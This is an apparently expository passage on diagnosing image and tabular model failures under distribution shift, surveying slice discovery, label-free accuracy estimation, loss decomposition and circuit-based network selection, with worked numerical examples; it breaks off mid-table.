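Johnson and colleagues then checked the 180 hypotheses. They used CLIP to search for images that matched each description and confirmed up to 40 matches per description by hand. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on images of the object in general. They dropped 44 hypotheses that had fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136.

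| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

With both methods, the description fitted significantly more images than it did with random errors, but only Domino gave a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong by this standard. The study was small, with one network and standard errors of about 7 points, and its participants had no special knowledge of the images.

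The number of images that fitted a description didn't predict whether the hypothesis was correct. Among the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these two methods. Developers of slice discovery methods had often treated a clear common theme as a sign that a slice was real.

A method that searches for groups of errors can mislead because it may pick out the errors within a group and leave out most of the correct predictions. Suppose the validation set contains 2,000 photographs of dogs, 200 of which show dogs on sofas, and the network gets 10% wrong both overall and on the sofa photographs. A search for similar-looking images with many errors could return 15 of the 20 sofa errors and only five of the 180 correct predictions. The network is wrong on 75% of the images returned, so a person would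 conclude that it fails on dogs on sofas and might collect hundreds of new photographs unnecessarily.

Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the methods' design, which is meant to return sets with many errors. MCSD has the same weakness because its limit on slice size forces it to choose among equally well linked images, and it favours those with a high loss. Benchmarks with planted slices hide the problem because the model really does perform worse on the planted groups.

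The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each set, and all three described the same group for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, they described three different groups. All three described one slice as "broccoli on pizza", but a company that has only one person's description can't tell whether a colleague would have agreed.

### Checking the complete group

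A direct check is to find every member of the suspected group, including those the network got right, and measure the network's accuracy on all of them. For the dogs on sofas, accuracy would be 90%, the same as for dogs in general.

SemSlicer, by Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), finds the examples in a text dataset that have a property the user names, such as "related to Muslims". A language model answers yes or no for every example, using a prompt that includes eight examples labelled by a stronger model. Keyword search is a poor substitute because it misses many relevant examples. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. A longer list of expressions, written after reading 30% of those reviews, raised this to 65%.

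Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups in four datasets for which labels already existed. Without human help, the best version had an average F1 score of 72% for finding the right examples. According to the existing labels, seven groups had significantly lower accuracy than the whole dataset. SemSlicer flagged all seven and wrongly flagged one other. Labelling 6,000 comments with SemSlicer took about 15 minutes and cost $1.70 per group, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers.

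Imperfect labels can still lead to the right conclusion about a group, because wrongly included examples usually only shrink the accuracy gap. Suppose the network is right on 50% of a group and on 70% of the other examples. If 30% of the examples that SemSlicer selects don't belong to the group, the measured accuracy is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56%, which is still clearly low. The labels can mislead if the language model wrongly includes examples that the network tends to get wrong. Something like this may have caused the false alarm on hateful comments about gay people, where the network was right on 70.6% of the true group but on 63.8% of the examples that SemSlicer selected.

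For text, this answers the objection for a given hypothesis, because the test no longer depends on a selected set of errors. It doesn't help anyone come up with the hypothesis, so Yang and colleagues see slice discovery as a way to generate ideas and their own method as a way to check them. They didn't test images, but the company could ask a vision-language model the same yes-or-no question about each photograph.

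GH-ESD does roughly that, and it covers both steps. It scores all the objects against a hypothesis, including those that the network detected correctly, so it can't be misled by a sample made up mostly of errors. It only partly answers the objection, because it tests for a rising error rate within the group and doesn't compare the group with everything else. Comparing the two error rates directly, as SemSlicer does, would fix this.

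*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the checking to the user. This tool for object detectors clusters only the errors, then adds the correct detections close to each cluster before computing the cluster's precision and recall. Users can also define a new group by typing a description or selecting examples, and the tool computes the same figures for it. The figures therefore include correct detections as well as errors, but closeness in an embedding space is a less reliable criterion for group membership than a clear yes-or-no judgement of whether a detection has a stated property.

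A group can have a high error rate by chance, especially if it is small or one of many tested. If the network makes errors on 10% of all photographs, a group of 40 with the same underlying error rate has about a 4% chance of containing at least eight errors, which is at least twice the usual rate. A company that checks 100 such groups would expect to find about four that look this bad. It can guard against this by testing the suspicious groups on photographs that weren't used to find them, or by requiring stronger evidence the more groups it tests. Zhang and colleagues report that one version of GH-ESD's test gives stable results under the second kind of correction.

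## Tracing the errors to a change in the data

Suppose the company's search of its validation photographs shows that the network does badly on pictures taken in snow. How much this matters in the target depends on how many target pictures show snow, which the company can count without knowing any image's correct class. Most of the methods below similarly use labelled source data to measure how badly the network does under particular conditions, then use unlabelled target data to work out how often those conditions occur.

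### Reweighting slices by their share of the target

Suppose 10% of the validation photographs show snow. The network classifies 60% of these correctly and 95% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. The company then receives unlabelled photographs from a colder region, and half of them show snow. If the network does as well on each group as before, its accuracy there is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 95 = 77.5%. The share of photographs showing snow rose by 40 points, and the network is 35 points less accurate on them, which accounts for the whole fall of 0.4 × 35 = 14 points.

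Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, extend this to many overlapping slices. The user writes slicing functions, which are short rules that decide from the input alone whether it has some property. A rule for film reviews might check for the word "not". Each validation example then gets a weight that reflects how much more common its combination of properties $g(x)$ is in the target:

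$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_t(g(x))}{p_s(g(x))}$$

In the example, a snow photograph has a weight of 5 and any other photograph a weight of 0.56. With ten properties there are 1,024 combinations, and many would be too rare to count reliably. Mandoline therefore treats the logarithm of the weight as a sum, with one term for each property and one for each pair of properties that the user marks as related. It chooses the values of these terms that make the reweighted validation set most closely resemble the target. The user can also enter an estimate of how often each rule is wrong.

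Weighting on a few properties avoids errors that irrelevant differences can cause when weighting on whole images. If a new camera adds a faint mark to every target photograph, a method that compares all the features finds no similar validation photographs to weight more heavily. A rule that checks only for snow is unaffected by the mark. Chen, Goel and colleagues simulated this with an irrelevant feature that every target example had and few source examples did. As the feature became rarer in the source, the error of weighting on all features grew until the estimate was worse than no adjustment, while Mandoline's relative error was 1%.

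A company can't always use the output of a slice discovery method directly. Domino's slicing functions, for example, take the correct label as an input, so they don't run on unlabelled images. The company would have to describe the slice in words and ask a vision-language model whether each target photograph fits the description. It would also have to measure accuracy on the whole group, not just on the images that the search returned. In the earlier example of dogs on sofas, the network was right on only 25% of the returned images. If half the target images showed dogs on sofas, using that figure would give an estimated accuracy of 57.5% instead of the correct 90%.

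### How accurate the reweighted estimates are

The table gives Mandoline's mean absolute error in percentage points. The middle column shows a standard alternative, which derives the weights from a classifier trained on all the features to tell source from target.

| Task and shift | No adjustment | Weighting on all features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA), blurred images rise from 1% to 30% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
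| Online comments (CivilComments), changed mix of groups mentioned | 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Sentence pairs, from one genre (SNLI) to many (MNLI) | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The researchers made the shifts in the faces and comments by resampling known groups, so the slices captured the change by construction. The shift in the sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, is more realistic because nobody had a list of what differed between the two collections. Chen, Goel and colleagues used slices based on the network's predicted class and the entropy of its output. Mandoline's largest error across eight networks was 5.9 points, compared with 15.6 for the unadjusted source accuracy. However, these slices describe the network's outputs, not the sentences, so they help estimate the loss but don't identify what changed in the data. They would also be unreliable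 if the network were confidently wrong.

In a further experiment, the error in Mandoline's estimate depended heavily on the choice of slices. The target was HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence doesn't follow from the first in only 1.7% of such pairs in SNLI, but in half of those in HANS. With a single slice for shared words, Mandoline's estimate was off by 16.9 points. Three more kinds of slice reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the weights from the all-features classifier as another slice reduced it to 0.6. But Chen, Goel and colleagues had moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the source data. Without target labels, a user also couldn't have told which estimate was off by 16.9 points and which by 0.6.

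### Changes that reweighting misses

Reweighting assumes that the network is as accurate on each slice in the target as in the source. Suppose the snow in the colder region is deeper and hides the animals' legs, so that accuracy on snow photographs drops from 60% to 45%. The true accuracy is then 70%, but the estimate is still 77.5%, because the weights depend only on the share of photographs that show snow. The estimate is 7.5 points too high, half of the 15-point drop, because half the target photographs show snow. Chen, Goel and colleagues prove a bound on Mandoline's error that includes a term for this case. The term grows with the change in relevant properties that the user's slices don't capture, and more data doesn't reduce it.

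A group that is absent from the validation data causes a different problem, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose the target is 50% snow, 20% ordinary photographs and 30% night-vision images, which the company has never labelled. The snow and ordinary photographs contribute 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 49 correct predictions in every 100 images. Ignoring the night-vision images and rescaling the rest gives 49/70 = 70%, but this assumes that the network does as well on night-vision images as on the others. From the data, the company can conclude only that the accuracy lies between 49% and 79%.

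For the drawings in the running example, this range would be 0% to 100%, because no validation image is a drawing. Slices that ignore style, such as "shows an animal", occur in both sets and would give an estimate. But that estimate depends on the assumption that the network does as well on drawn animals as on photographed ones, which is what the company wants to find out.

### Estimating the new class proportions

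Under label shift, the groups whose shares change are the classes themselves. A company can't count them directly, but it can infer them from the network's predictions. An earlier section did this for two classes, and Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the general method, black box shift estimation. It uses the confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of validation inputs that belong to class $j$ and that the network assigns to class $i$. If each class looks as it did, the network makes the same mistakes on it as before, so

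$$\mu=C\,w\quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat w=\hat C^{-1}\hat\mu$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the share of target inputs that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_j$ is the share of class $j$ in the target divided by its share in the source.

Suppose cats, dogs and wolves are equally common in the validation set, and the network classifies them as follows.

| True class | Called cat | Called dog | Called wolf |
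|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Dog | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Wolf | 0% | 20% | 80% |

On the target data, the network classifies 15% of the images as cats, 49% as dogs and 36% as wolves. The only class proportions that would produce these predictions are 10% cats, 60% dogs and 30% wolves. Weighting the accuracy on each class by these proportions gives 0.1 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 = 75%, compared with 80% on the validation set. The drop comes from the larger share of dogs, the class on which the network is least accurate.

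The method needs label shift to hold and every class in the target to occur in the source. It also needs the matrix $C$ to be invertible, which fails if the network treats two classes exactly alike or never predicts some class. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the network's probabilities instead of its predicted classes, or merging the classes it can't separate. The method still works if the network is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the estimate then needs more data. The bound on the squared error of $\hat w$ grows with $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $C$ and approaches zero as $C$ gets closer to being non-invertible. If $\sigma_{\min}$ halves, the same bound takes about four times as many inputs.

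The formula can give a negative share, which is impossible. In the earlier example of round-faced and long-nosed animals, the network called every cat a cat and also called 20% of the dogs cats. If it calls only 15% of the animals in a new target set cats, the formula gives a cat share of −6%. With a small target set, this can happen by chance, and Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero when retraining. With a large one, it means that the label shift assumption is wrong, because under label shift the network would call at least 20% of the animals cats, whatever the mixture of cats and dogs.

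Lipton and colleagues also describe a more general check, which reweights the source images by $\hat w$ and compares their features with those of the target images. If label shift holds, the difference should be no larger than sampling error would produce. Passing the check doesn't prove label shift, because in the round-faced example covariate shift fits the target inputs just as well. Their experiments use handwritten digits and small photographs, with label shifts they created by resampling, so they don't show how well the estimate works on natural shifts.

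### When the labels and a few features change together

Real shifts often change the class proportions within some groups and not others. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, while customers who share a state and an outcome look much as they did. They call this a sparse joint shift. The labels $y$ and a few features $x_I$ may change together in any way, but the other features $x_{I^c}$ must keep their distribution given those:

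$$p_s(x_{I^c}\mid x_I,y)=p_t(x_{I^c}\mid x_I,y)$$

SEES reweights the source examples, with weights that depend only on the label and a small set of features $x_I$. Label shift is the special case where $x_I$ is empty. The method searches for the features and weights that make the feature distribution of the reweighted source data match the target's. When features take only a few fixed values, it tries each candidate set, solves a linear regression for the weights, and keeps the set that fits best. The chosen features serve as the explanation, and reweighting the source errors estimates the change in accuracy.

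This works only if a single joint distribution fits the target features. Chen, Zaharia and Zou derive the condition for that. Roughly, the unshifted features must differ enough between classes to determine how the labels and the shifted features have changed. The condition can't hold if more than half of the features may have shifted.

One example of the method uses a model that predicts COVID-19 test results from patient data. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people test positive. In the simulated target data, the rate is 80% for older people and 50% for younger ones, as might happen with a new variant. The correct weights are 80/40 = 2 for older people who test positive, 20/60 = 0.33 for older people who test negative, and 1.25 and 0.83 for the younger ones. The share of older people stayed the same while the distributions of most other features changed, so comparing the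 features one at a time would have suggested that age was not involved. SEES identified age and estimated that accuracy had fallen by 16.7 points, when the true fall was 15.5. Black box shift estimation gave 26.3 points, and KLIEP, a standard method for covariate shift, gave 1.6.

SEES was bound to do well there, because Chen, Zaharia and Zou simulated exactly the kind of shift it assumes. They also tested it on census data from different states or years, where nobody knows which features shifted. The table shows the root mean square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

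| Task | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | Black box shift estimation | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Health insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The version for continuous features had the lowest error on all three tasks. The discrete version did slightly worse than black box shift estimation on health insurance, although the paper describes SEES as consistently better. These errors show that the weights were useful, but not that the features SEES selected had actually changed. SEES also needs a table with named features. A company with images would first have to tag each one with attributes such as background and lighting, and its results would depend on the tags.

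### Comparing what the model relies on

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, ask which features a model uses differently on the target data. They use Shapley values to split each prediction into contributions from the features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The researchers then train a simple classifier to distinguish contributions on source data from those on target data. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the model is using its inputs as before. If it succeeds, its coefficients show which features the model uses differently.

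Comparing contributions has two advantages over comparing inputs. A feature the model doesn't use has a contribution of zero, so a change in that feature doesn't trigger an alert. Contributions can also reveal changes in how features are related. In one simulation, the model predicted the product of two features. The correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2, while the distribution of each feature stayed the same. With 50,000 samples, tests on the separate features detected no difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

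In a test on census data, a model trained on 2014 data from California predicted whether people in other states and Puerto Rico commuted for more than 20 minutes in 2018. The feature contributions differed most in Puerto Rico, and citizenship status had the largest change there. A company could follow this up by checking, for example, whether the two data sets record citizenship in the same way.

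Feature contributions can change without a loss of accuracy. In another of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the target is the sum of two features, and the features swap ranges. A linear model that adds them remains as accurate as before, but the contributions of both features shift. Mougan and colleagues state that the method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy, and leave its use on images and text as an open question.

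### Telling a changed population from a broken pipeline

All these methods assume that the target data were recorded correctly, but a feature can also change because the software that records it has failed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates real changes from recording failures. In its running example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, or the system may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros.

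An example with invented numbers shows how much the cause matters. Of 1,000 labelled subscribers, 800 are active and 10% of them leave, while 200 are inactive and 80% of them leave. The model predicts that active subscribers stay and inactive ones leave, so it is right about 720 + 160 = 880 of them, or 88%. In the target data, 60% of the records show no activity.

- If people have changed, 60% of subscribers are now inactive, and the model is right on 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 = 84%.
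- If the matching failed for half the subscribers, 400 active ones appear inactive. The model predicts that these will leave and is right about only 40 of them. Adding the 160 correct predictions for inactive subscribers and 360 for the remaining active ones gives 560, or 56%.

Both cases produce the same activity figures, so you can't distinguish them from the figures alone. Reweighting the labelled data gives 84% either way. Leest and colleagues ran the comparison on real churn data and measured the error of the estimated F1 score. Reweighting was off by 0.01 when they simulated a change in behaviour and by 0.16 when they simulated a failed match. Optimal transport, which here pairs each target record with a similar labelled record and uses its label, was off by 0.41 for the change in behaviour and 0.05 for the failed match.

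Their solution is to use the logs that data systems already keep of details such as whether each match succeeded or how old a stored value is.

1. Compare the logs for the labelled baseline with those for the target to find out which operations changed. For example, matches may now fail for half the records.
2. Reproduce the fault on the labelled baseline, by deleting the same features from half its records and filling the gaps as the live system does.
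3. Reweight the baseline so that its population resembles the target's, using only features that the fault didn't affect.
4. Run the model on the altered baseline and compare its predictions with the known labels.

Repeating the test with one fault undone estimates how much accuracy a repair would recover.

Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve public tabular data sets and three that run over time. They added six kinds of fault, including missing fields, failed matches, outdated values and changed category codes. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. The last three columns show the results for their method when it reproduces only the change in population, only the faults, or both.

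| Data and fault | No adjustment | Reweighting | Optimal transport | Population only | Faults only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tables, missing values | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Public tables, changed codes or scales | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Subscribers leaving, missing values | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Subscribers leaving, outdated values | 12.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
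| Subscribers leaving, changed codes or scales | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Loan defaults, missing values | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Loan defaults, changed codes or scales | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

Reproducing both changes gave the lowest error in every row, though for the subscribers and loans it often beat the best alternative by less than a point. It wasn't best on every measure, as the unadjusted source figure was closer for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values (2.9 against 3.4).

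The repair estimates may be more useful, since engineers can use them to decide what to fix. In a simulated twelve-week run of the subscriber model, user profile matching failed for a large share of records in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting a changed payment code offered the largest gain that week. In week 12, restoring an outdated activity feature would have lowered the F1 score.

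Like every method that works without target labels, this one can miss a drop in performance. It missed a sharp one in week 8 of the run, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues don't know the cause, but the drop was in the data before they added any faults. All the faults in the study were simulated, and the main results assume that engineers have identified each fault correctly. When Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once and hid some from the method, its errors rose with the number hidden. They tested only tabular data, but a company could apply the same idea to images. If a software update had started to squash pictures, the company could squash its labelled photographs in the same way and measure the drop in performance.

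### What target labels add

Other methods use some labelled target data to break down a loss of accuracy, which shows what the label-free versions leave out. In the snow example, accuracy falls 21.5 points, from 91.5% to 70%, because there is more snow and because the network does worse on the new snow.

The simplest decomposition makes the changes one at a time. Adding the snow lowers overall accuracy by 14 points, as Mandoline would estimate, and then reducing the accuracy on snow lowers it by another 7.5. The order matters. If accuracy on snow falls first, when only 10% of the images show snow, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, and adding the snow then lowers it by 20. Shapley attribution, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues applied to this problem in 2023, averages over the orders, so here it attributes 17 points to the extra snow and 4.5 to the lower accuracy on snow. With more than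 two changes, it needs a causal graph that shows which variables influence which, so that each mechanism can change separately.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the causal graph. Their method, DISDE, compares the source and the target on inputs that are common in both. It defines a shared distribution

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p_s(x)\,p_t(x)}{p_s(x)+p_t(x)}$$

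which is high only where both are high, and estimates it with a classifier that tells source inputs from target inputs. It then moves from the source to the shared inputs, switches from source labels to target labels there, and moves on to the target. In the snow example, the shared distribution has 21% snow, and the three steps cost 3.7, 3.1 and 14.7 points.

| Method | How it divides the 21.5 points |
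|---|---|
| One change at a time | 14 for more snow, 7.5 for lower accuracy on snow |
| Shapley attribution | 17 for more snow, 4.5 for lower accuracy on snow |
| DISDE | 3.7 for more of the hard inputs that both sets share, 3.1 for changed accuracy on shared inputs, 14.7 for inputs more typical of the target |

All three divisions are correct by their own definitions, so a company shouldn't read much into the exact split. Cai and colleagues say the share of the loss assigned to DISDE's first or last step can be somewhat arbitrary. The middle step matters most for choosing a remedy. If its share is large, the relation between inputs and labels has changed, and the company needs new labels or new features. If its share is small, reweighting the old data or collecting more of the unfamiliar inputs may be enough.

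Without target labels, the company can compute only the parts of the loss that use source accuracy, such as the 14 points for more snow or DISDE's 3.7. It can't compute the 7.5 points for worse results on snow, so it would conclude that extra snow explains the whole loss. It would then probably train on more of its old snow photographs, which don't show the deep snow that caused part of the loss.

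Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use target labels to look for subgroups where a model has lost accuracy. Their framework, SHIFT, tests whether any large enough subgroup has lost more accuracy than a set tolerance. It runs this test separately for losses from changes in the inputs and losses from changes in the labels given the inputs. If it finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a change in a few variables could account for the loss.

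One case shows how this can lead to a repair. A model that predicted which patients would return to hospital was 6.1% less accurate at a second hospital. SHIFT found a subgroup with 42% of the second hospital's patients, where accuracy had fallen by 15.4%, and flagged the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both kinds of change. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected the extraction, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Leest and colleagues look for this kind of data fault in logs, but here the researchers found it using labels and a manual check.

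SHIFT's second stage flags a variable when the test fails to rule out that variable as an adequate explanation, so with little data it may flag many variables. Singh and colleagues therefore leave it to an expert to decide which of the flagged variables is the real cause.

### Testing a suspected cause on generated images

Reweighting would attribute the errors to snow even if snow weren't the cause. People may photograph animals from further away in winter, and the network may fail because the animals look small in the pictures. To separate the effects of snow and distance, the company needs pictures that differ only in the snow, and it is unlikely to have them.

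In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) propose generating labelled test pictures. The user names a change, such as a snowy background, and an image generator produces pictures of each class with that change. Each picture comes with a label because the user chooses the class. The user can then measure the network's accuracy on dogs in snow, for example, without collecting new photographs.

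The generated pictures can differ from the real ones in ways other than the intended change. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues found that several obvious ways of generating them often introduced additional shifts. If the company asks for "a dog in the snow", the generator may favour huskies, or draw the dog smaller than in the company's photographs. To reduce these differences, the researchers use textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for each class from the dataset's own images. A prompt with this word should produce dogs like those in the dataset. They applied the method to ImageNet with changes in background, lighting and the objects' attributes.

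Generated pictures without snow help separate the effect of snow from the effect of the generator. Suppose the network is right on 95% of real photographs without snow, 88% of generated pictures without snow and 70% of generated pictures with snow. Accuracy falls by 25 points from the first set to the last, but 7 of those points come from the generator, so snow accounts for at most 18. Adding "snow" to the prompt may also change other things, such as making the animals smaller or producing more huskies, and these changes may account for some of the 18 points, so someone has to look at the pictures. The generator may also draw the wrong animal or leave it out, which makes the label wrong and can cause a correct prediction to be counted as an error.

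## Predicting failure from the network's internal workings

The methods in the previous section search the data for the cause of errors, but part of the cause may be how the network computes its answers. Two networks can classify the same photographs equally well even if only one relies on a shortcut, such as the grass behind a dog. That network will probably fail on a dog drawn on white paper. Accuracy on photographs may not reveal this difference, so several recent methods examine the computation inside the network.

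### How to extract a circuit

Most of these methods start from a circuit, the part of the network's computation graph that produces a given behaviour. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them in a series of layers. Its nodes are the attention heads, which move information between patches, and the small feed-forward networks that follow them in each layer. An edge links two components if the later one takes the earlier one's output as input.

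One can measure how much an edge matters by removing it and comparing the network's outputs. Removing an edge usually means replacing the value it carries with its average over the dataset. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, give every edge a weight instead of sorting edges into those inside and outside the circuit. Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, gives their formula for the weight of an edge $e$:

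$$c(e)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M_{\setminus e}(x)\,\|\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's output probabilities for input $x$, $M_{\setminus e}(x)$ is the output without the edge, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the network gives a photograph a probability of .90 for "dog" and .10 for "cat". If removing one edge lowers "dog" to .60, the divergence is 0.31. If removing another edge lowers "dog" only to .88, the divergence is 0.002. The calculation needs no labels because it compares only the network's outputs with and without the edge.

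Removing every edge in turn takes too long. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and its other components add more edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the weights together. It multiplies the difference between an edge's actual value and its average by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. This linear estimate can be poor if the output doesn't change at a constant rate. EAP-IG refines it by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values.

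The supplement to *Inside-Out* compares extraction methods by their faithfulness. One keeps the $k$ edges with the highest weights, replaces all the others with their averages, and measures how much of the network's output survives:

$$f(C_k)=1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,y_{C_k})}{\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,y_{\varnothing})}$$

Here $y$ is the output of the whole network, $y_{C_k}$ is the output of the circuit, and $y_{\varnothing}$ is the output of the network with every edge replaced. A circuit that reproduces the output exactly scores 1. The supplement gives a different denominator, $1-\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,y_{\varnothing})$, under which even the whole network could never score 1. The table shows the distance from a score of 1 for ViT-B/16, averaged over all circuit sizes, so lower is better.

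| Extraction method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Removing edges one at a time | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| EAP-IG | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Information flow routes | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Uniform gradient sampling was by far the most faithful on the two photographic datasets, but it needs so many gradient calculations that Peng, Ma and colleagues chose EAP-IG. EAP-IG is still slow, taking 1.6 seconds on one graphics card to turn a batch of 32 images into a circuit, compared with 0.12 seconds to classify the batch.

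A network doesn't necessarily depend on a faithful circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness establishes how much performance a circuit can support, but other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. Suppose a network has two routes from an animal's ears to the answer "dog", and either is enough. Each route alone is faithful, but removing one changes nothing. Removing edges one at a time would therefore give both routes a weight near zero, even though the network fails when both are removed. *Slaying the Hydra* measures the network's dependence on a circuit separately, by removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact.

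### Choosing a network by the depth of its connections

Suppose the company has several vision transformers that do well on photographs, and a set of unlabelled drawings. Peng, Ma and colleagues propose the Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) for choosing among them. One extracts each network's circuit and combines the edge weights into a table $\Lambda$, where $\Lambda_{ij}$ measures how strongly layer $j$ depends on layer $i$. According to Paper Notes, the score is

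$$\text{DDB}=\log\frac{\sum_{\text{deep}}\Lambda_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{shallow}}\Lambda_{ij}}$$

A high score means the network depends mostly on its later layers. A setting $\tau$ determines which layers count as shallow or deep. With $\tau$ = 0.3, the first three layers of a ten-layer network are shallow and the last three are deep. One version of the score uses connections throughout the network, another focuses on those between deep layers, and a third, DDB-out, uses only the direct connections to the output.

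Suppose network A's direct connections to the output have a total weight of .60 from its deep layers and .05 from its shallow layers. Its DDB-out is ln(.60/.05) = 2.5. If the corresponding weights in network B are .40 and .20, its DDB-out is 0.7, so the company should choose A.

The reasoning is that early layers respond to things like colour and texture, which change between photographs and drawings, while later layers represent whole objects. Peng, Ma and colleagues derived the score from experiments rather than from this idea. They took many networks with known target accuracy and searched for the combination of layer-to-layer connections that correlated best with that accuracy. The best combinations varied between tasks, but most showed a strong contrast between shallow and deep layers, and they used this contrast as the score.

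They built the pool from six starting points: random weights and five kinds of pretraining, including two versions of CLIP. They varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and trained either the whole network or only its final layer. This gave 144 networks for each task on PACS and on Terra Incognita, a set of animal photographs from fixed cameras, and 72 for Camelyon17. For PACS, they trained on one style and tested on each of the others, which gives 12 tasks. Terra Incognita's four camera locations give another 12, and Camelyon17's different hospitals give two. The supplement's text mentions 34 tasks, but its figures show these 26.

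For networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches, the rank correlation between DDB-out and target accuracy was 0.91. Source accuracy alone reached 0.89 on the same task, because the pool contains networks that are easy to tell apart. On PACS, networks with random starting weights averaged 48% accuracy on the source and 20% on the targets, while those pretrained on a large version of ImageNet averaged 97% and 68%. Choosing among five well-trained candidates is harder, and these correlations don't show how well DDB would do it.

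Target labels also influenced the score's design. Peng, Ma and colleagues found the contrast between shallow and deep layers on the same tasks that they used to test the score, so the test isn't independent. They also identified the best $\tau$ by comparing scores with known target accuracies. For the version that concentrates on deep layers, $R^2$ with target accuracy was 0.75 at $\tau$ = 0.3 but below 0.5 at every other setting they tried. DDB-out is much less sensitive to $\tau$, with an $R^2$ between 0.74 and 0.80 at every setting.

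### Monitoring a network by changes in its circuit

Once the company has chosen a network, it needs to know which new sets of images the network handles badly. DDB is less useful for this. Peng, Ma and colleagues found that the broad pattern of dependence between layers stays fairly stable when one network meets different data, while the weights of individual edges change. Their second score, the Circuit Shift Score (CSS), measures this change by extracting one circuit from source inputs and another from target inputs:

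$$\text{CSS}=d\big(R(c_s),R(c_t)\big)$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the edge weights on source and target, $R$ is a way of representing them, and $d$ is a distance. Some versions use the list of weights as $R$ and compare the lists by angle, straight-line distance or rank correlation. Others treat the circuits as graphs and compare, for example, which edges are among the strongest. The table shows invented weights for five edges.

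| Edge | Weight on photographs | Weight on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| A | .31 | .09 |
| B | .20 | .22 |
| C | .08 | .30 |
| D | .03 | .02 |
| E | .01 | .01 |

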